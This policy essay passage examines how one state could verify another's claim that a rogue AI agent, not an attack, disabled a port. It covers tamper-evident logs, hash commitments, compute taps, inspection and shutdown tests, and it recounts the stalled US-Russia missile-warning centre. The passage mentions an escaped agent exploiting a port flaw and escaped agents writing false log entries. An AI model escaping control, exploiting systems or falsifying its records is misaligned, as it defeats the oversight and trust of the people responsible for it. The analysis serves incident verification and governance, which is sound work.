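Nuclear accidents and tests leave physical traces that other countries can collect without permission. Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident, and seismometers abroad recorded all six of North Korea's underground nuclear tests. An escaped AI agent produces no fallout or tremor, and most of the records that explain its actions are on other people's computers. Satellite images of A's data centres would not help much either, because the buildings look the same whatever the computers inside are running. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without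 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that computing power has many more ordinary uses than the material in nuclear bombs.

B therefore depends on A for most of the evidence, which could take six forms:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators that B can test | A knows what the agent did, and is giving up that access | The flaw, and how A detects intrusions | Yes |
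| Tamper-evident logs | Nobody has changed the record since it was made | Customers' instructions and the agent's reasoning | Partly; few companies keep logs that outsiders can check |
| Commitments made before the event | A record or model already existed in this form | Almost nothing until A opens them | The method does, but no two governments use it for AI incidents |
| Records of computing use | A data centre's declared work matches its traffic | The scale and pattern of its work | Only as designs |
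| Inspection by a trusted third party | Probably the cause | The model, its code and the staff | No body has this job for AI |
| Visible shutdown | A can stop the agent | How much control A has over its companies | Yes for models on a company's own servers, no for downloaded copies |

B's engineers can search the port's records within minutes for the indicators A sent, a list of accounts and addresses. A match shows that A knows what the agent did, but an attacker would know that too. B can learn more by blocking everything on the list and watching for further intrusion. An attacker that sent a complete list would lose its access, and one that sent a partial list would have to use the accounts and addresses it left out or abandon the attack. If the intrusion continues, B has reason to suspect A but no proof, because A may have missed a copy of the agent.

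*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs for investigators, along with system documentation and information about the tools the system used. Logs can include the agent's written reasoning. In the port example, they might show the freight company's instruction to cut waiting times and the step at which the agent decided to try exploiting the flaw.

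The company could edit its server logs. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying", because whoever produces them also controls the computers that could change them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters even one character, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. This only works if somebody outside the company holds a recent hash, since otherwise the company could edit an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. It also doesn't catch entries that were false from the start, like the ones OpenAI's escaped agents made this summer.

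Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks it by how soon it is lost. The contents of the chips' working memory go first, sometimes before the model has finished answering. The full text the model was reading usually goes next, unless somebody logged it. The model weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them.

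Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented case in which an AI adviser steers a firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the cause with high confidence and the firm with medium confidence. An outside regulator can do so only with low confidence, partly because the developer has since updated the model. B would be in the regulator's position. If A showed it a model the following week, B could not be sure that it was the one that stopped the cranes. A should therefore order its companies to preserve their records at the same time as it asks B to save the port's logs.

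A company can commit to its records by depositing a hash of them with an outsider every hour, even when nothing is wrong, while keeping the records secret. If something happens, it reveals the records for the relevant hour, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the deposit. If the freight company's cloud provider did this, A could show B that the company gave its agent the instruction at noon, 14 hours before the cranes stopped. Only one deposit an hour can be allowed, or A could have hashes of several versions of the records deposited and reveal the most convenient version.

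An attacker could still have planted an innocent-looking instruction at noon as cover, but it would have had to plan the deception in advance. An honest company would have the record anyway. The record is therefore more likely to exist if the company is honest, which makes it evidence of honesty.

The same method works for models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a provider publish a hash of its model when it starts offering the model. The provider would also save some data for each token (a word or part of a word), at most about a kilobyte in open-source models, so that outsiders can audit a random sample of answers.

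Hardware could go further, because some processors have a sealed area that signs a statement identifying exactly which software ran inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) judges this feasible in the near term but finds that Google's and Amazon's main AI services don't offer it to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is more optimistic, citing a Microsoft service that lets anyone check which models and system prompts it has approved, and a technical approach that Anthropic has published. The two accounts are compatible, since publishing an approach doesn't mean offering it as a product. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that the secure modes of AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which is how most frontier models run.

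Even from a perfect statement of this kind, B would learn only which model ran, not who used it. A's navy could rent the same commercial agent as the freight company.

**Records of computing use.** Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device would calculate hashes of everything that passed and send only the hashes to the other state. Splitters that copy the light in the fibre would let the host state see that nothing else was leaving, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. If a question came up later, the host would give the original data to a secure facility, which would check it against the hashes.

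State B would not have to check every record. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). After an accident, B could ask for the records from the hours in question. Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

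But researchers have mostly designed such systems for treaties that limit the largest AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A freight agent and its copies would need far fewer chips, and some of the copies are in countries that would not be part of the agreement.

**Inspection.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them. An inspector whom both sides trusted could examine the logs, question the engineers and test the model, then give B a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. This would be valuable in the review two months later, but it couldn't help on the first night unless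 the inspectors were already in the building. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree beforehand on which inspectors to trust.

Baker and colleagues identify six independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use hardware, and a determined state could probably get around all of them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and each state's own intelligence, and they need relatively little preparation. On the night of the accident, B's own intelligence would probably be more useful than anything A could send. If A meant to attack, the port would probably not be the only target, so B would look for ships leaving harbour and for intrusions elsewhere. Finding neither would give B evidence of an accident without relying on A's word.

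**Shutdown.** A can announce that the copies on three particular servers will stop at 4:30, and B's engineers can check whether their traffic stops then. This shows that A can stop those copies, but an attacker could do the same. It counts in A's favour only because an attacker would be giving up something useful. Suspending every agent the freight company runs would be more convincing, because an attacker would be giving up more. This test would miss dormant copies.

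B should also be careful when combining evidence from one source. Two independent items, each with a fraction of 1/8, would lower B's estimate from 40% to about 1%. But a log and a commitment from the same cloud company are not independent, because one dishonest engineer could corrupt both.

### Why a government might conceal or deceive

Even if A is honest, it may withhold its evidence. The flaw in the port's software may also exist in A's own ports. If the agent found the flaw by itself, B would learn from the logs what A's commercial models can do. A's intelligence service may know about the copies only because it secretly watches servers in a third country. A's lawyers will worry that every detail could support a claim for damages, and companies will want to protect their own secrets. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes this tension between openness, privacy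 and security as a general drawback of such signals.

Secrecy also makes the evidence less useful to everyone else. Suppose it stops half of the honest states that could have supplied the evidence, so that only 40% of states with real accidents do. Supplying the evidence now lowers B's belief from 40% to 14%, instead of to 8%. If the evidence is missing, B's belief rises only to 50%, because most honest states don't supply it either. Governments would do better to agree in peacetime on a few items that they will always be able to release.

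A state may also pass on false information that it believes. In the hotline exchange of June 1967, Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about Israel halting its operations in Syria was "not borne out". Moscow evidently had other sources. Miller comments that Johnson seemed at times either uninformed or dishonest, and Kosygin had no easy way to tell which. A state would run the same risk whenever it vouched for a company it did not control.

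A could also send a deliberate false alarm to learn how B reacts, including which agency answers, how quickly B closes accounts and whether B has already noticed A's real spies. A could even use the list of accounts as an attack, by including ones that the port needs to operate. B can protect itself by checking each account before disabling it, and by confirming receipt without revealing which items matched. But these precautions would also slow down an honest exchange, in which A's engineers need to know what B has found.

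Regular use is probably the best protection against false alarms. A government that sends accurate messages every month has much more to lose by lying than one whose channel has been silent for three years, because it has built a reputation for accuracy.

### The centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once agreed to compare their missile warnings in a shared building. In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin decided to exchange early-warning data because Washington feared that Russia's decaying system could lead to a mistaken launch. A temporary version operated over the New Year of 2000, when American and Russian officers worked side by side in Colorado Springs in case the Year 2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. The senior American officer on the first shift told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that they were offering "an extra set of eyes and ears".

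The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), which the United States and Russia signed in Moscow on 4 June, called for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center run by officers from both countries. When either side's satellites or radars detected a launch, its officers would report the launch's time, place and direction, the general type of missile, and where and when it was likely to land, in nearly real time if possible. The exchange would start with the two countries' own long-range missiles and most of their space rockets, and later expand to shorter-range missiles and other countries' launches. The officers would also have to resolve "ambiguous situations" together.

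The memorandum protected secrets by providing that "the sources of the data shall not be specified", so each side could pass on a warning without revealing which satellite had detected the launch. The same rule in an AI channel could let A report the escaped copies without saying how it found them. However, withholding the source makes it harder for the other side to judge how reliable the report is.

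Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) put the cost at $7 million and gave June 2001 as the expected completion date for the centre, which would be in a renovated schoolhouse. But the memorandum had left taxes and liability for later, and construction could not start until the liability agreements were in force. Russia wanted the Americans to pay tax on the equipment they brought in and to accept liability for the construction. A Pentagon official said, in a report on the Fox News website (2015) that seems to date from 2001, that testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these points within two months, but they did not settle them in that time.

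In 2006 the two governments resolved a similar dispute over another project, which raised hopes for the centre. The following spring, two Russian officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the centre's future now depended on an American plan to base ten missile interceptors in Poland. The magazine's article, *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, reports that Moscow did not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country that was building missile defences in Europe. American officials were surprised because they had thought only minor issues remained. Presidents Obama and Medvedev revived the idea in 2009, but *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) found that the centre still did not exist. The memorandum's ten-year term had run out in June 2010. A later National Academies study suggested that the two countries could consider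 a coordination centre, perhaps a virtual one, but judged that they did not trust each other enough even to discuss it officially.

The centre might well have failed in the worst case. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "inherently ineffective" because the Russians might not believe American data. If Russian screens had shown American missiles on the way, the American officer in Moscow would have said there were none whether or not that was true, so the denial would not have been evidence. The objection is weaker for a research rocket from Norway or a missile test by a third country, because Washington would have had little reason to lie about those.

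The Cato paper proposed that the United States help Russia improve its satellites, so that Moscow could see for itself that nobody had fired. The equivalent for AI would be to help other countries' ports, banks and power companies keep better records of what happens on their networks, which would make B less dependent on A's word.

Still, the centre stalled for years over taxes and liability, and then over an unrelated dispute about missile defence, rather than because states disbelieved each other's warnings. An AI agreement that leaves liability to be settled later could fail in the same way.

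### Whether a voluntary channel needs verification

Supporters of modest designs, such as those proposed by Karson and Koh and by MacCarthy and Schonander, can reasonably reply that these designs impose no enforceable commitments, so states have nothing to cheat on. Much of the verification research addresses a different worry, that one state will limit its own AI while its rival secretly carries on.

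The reply holds for the part of A's message that helps B's engineers, because they can test it and find it useful without trusting A. Suppose that leaving a hijacked account open does B 50 times as much harm as blocking an innocent one for an hour. B should then block any account with more than about a 2% chance of being hijacked, and even a rival's warning would usually raise the chance above that level. The reply also holds for safety methods that the two governments exchange at the dialogue, since each can try them out at home.

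State B's leaders would need verification when deciding whether to stand down their forces, because they can't test state A's denial on their own network and a mistake could kill people. Verification would also matter if A asked for something expensive, such as closing a whole data centre, or if the two governments made voluntary reporting mandatory. With mandatory reporting, B would want to know about any accidents A had not reported.

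On the first night, though, A only has to give B's leaders a good enough reason to wait a little longer, not prove its innocence. A promise that B can check soon is well suited to that. If A writes at 3:55 that three of the copies will stop at 4:30, B risks a 35-minute delay by waiting to see whether they do.
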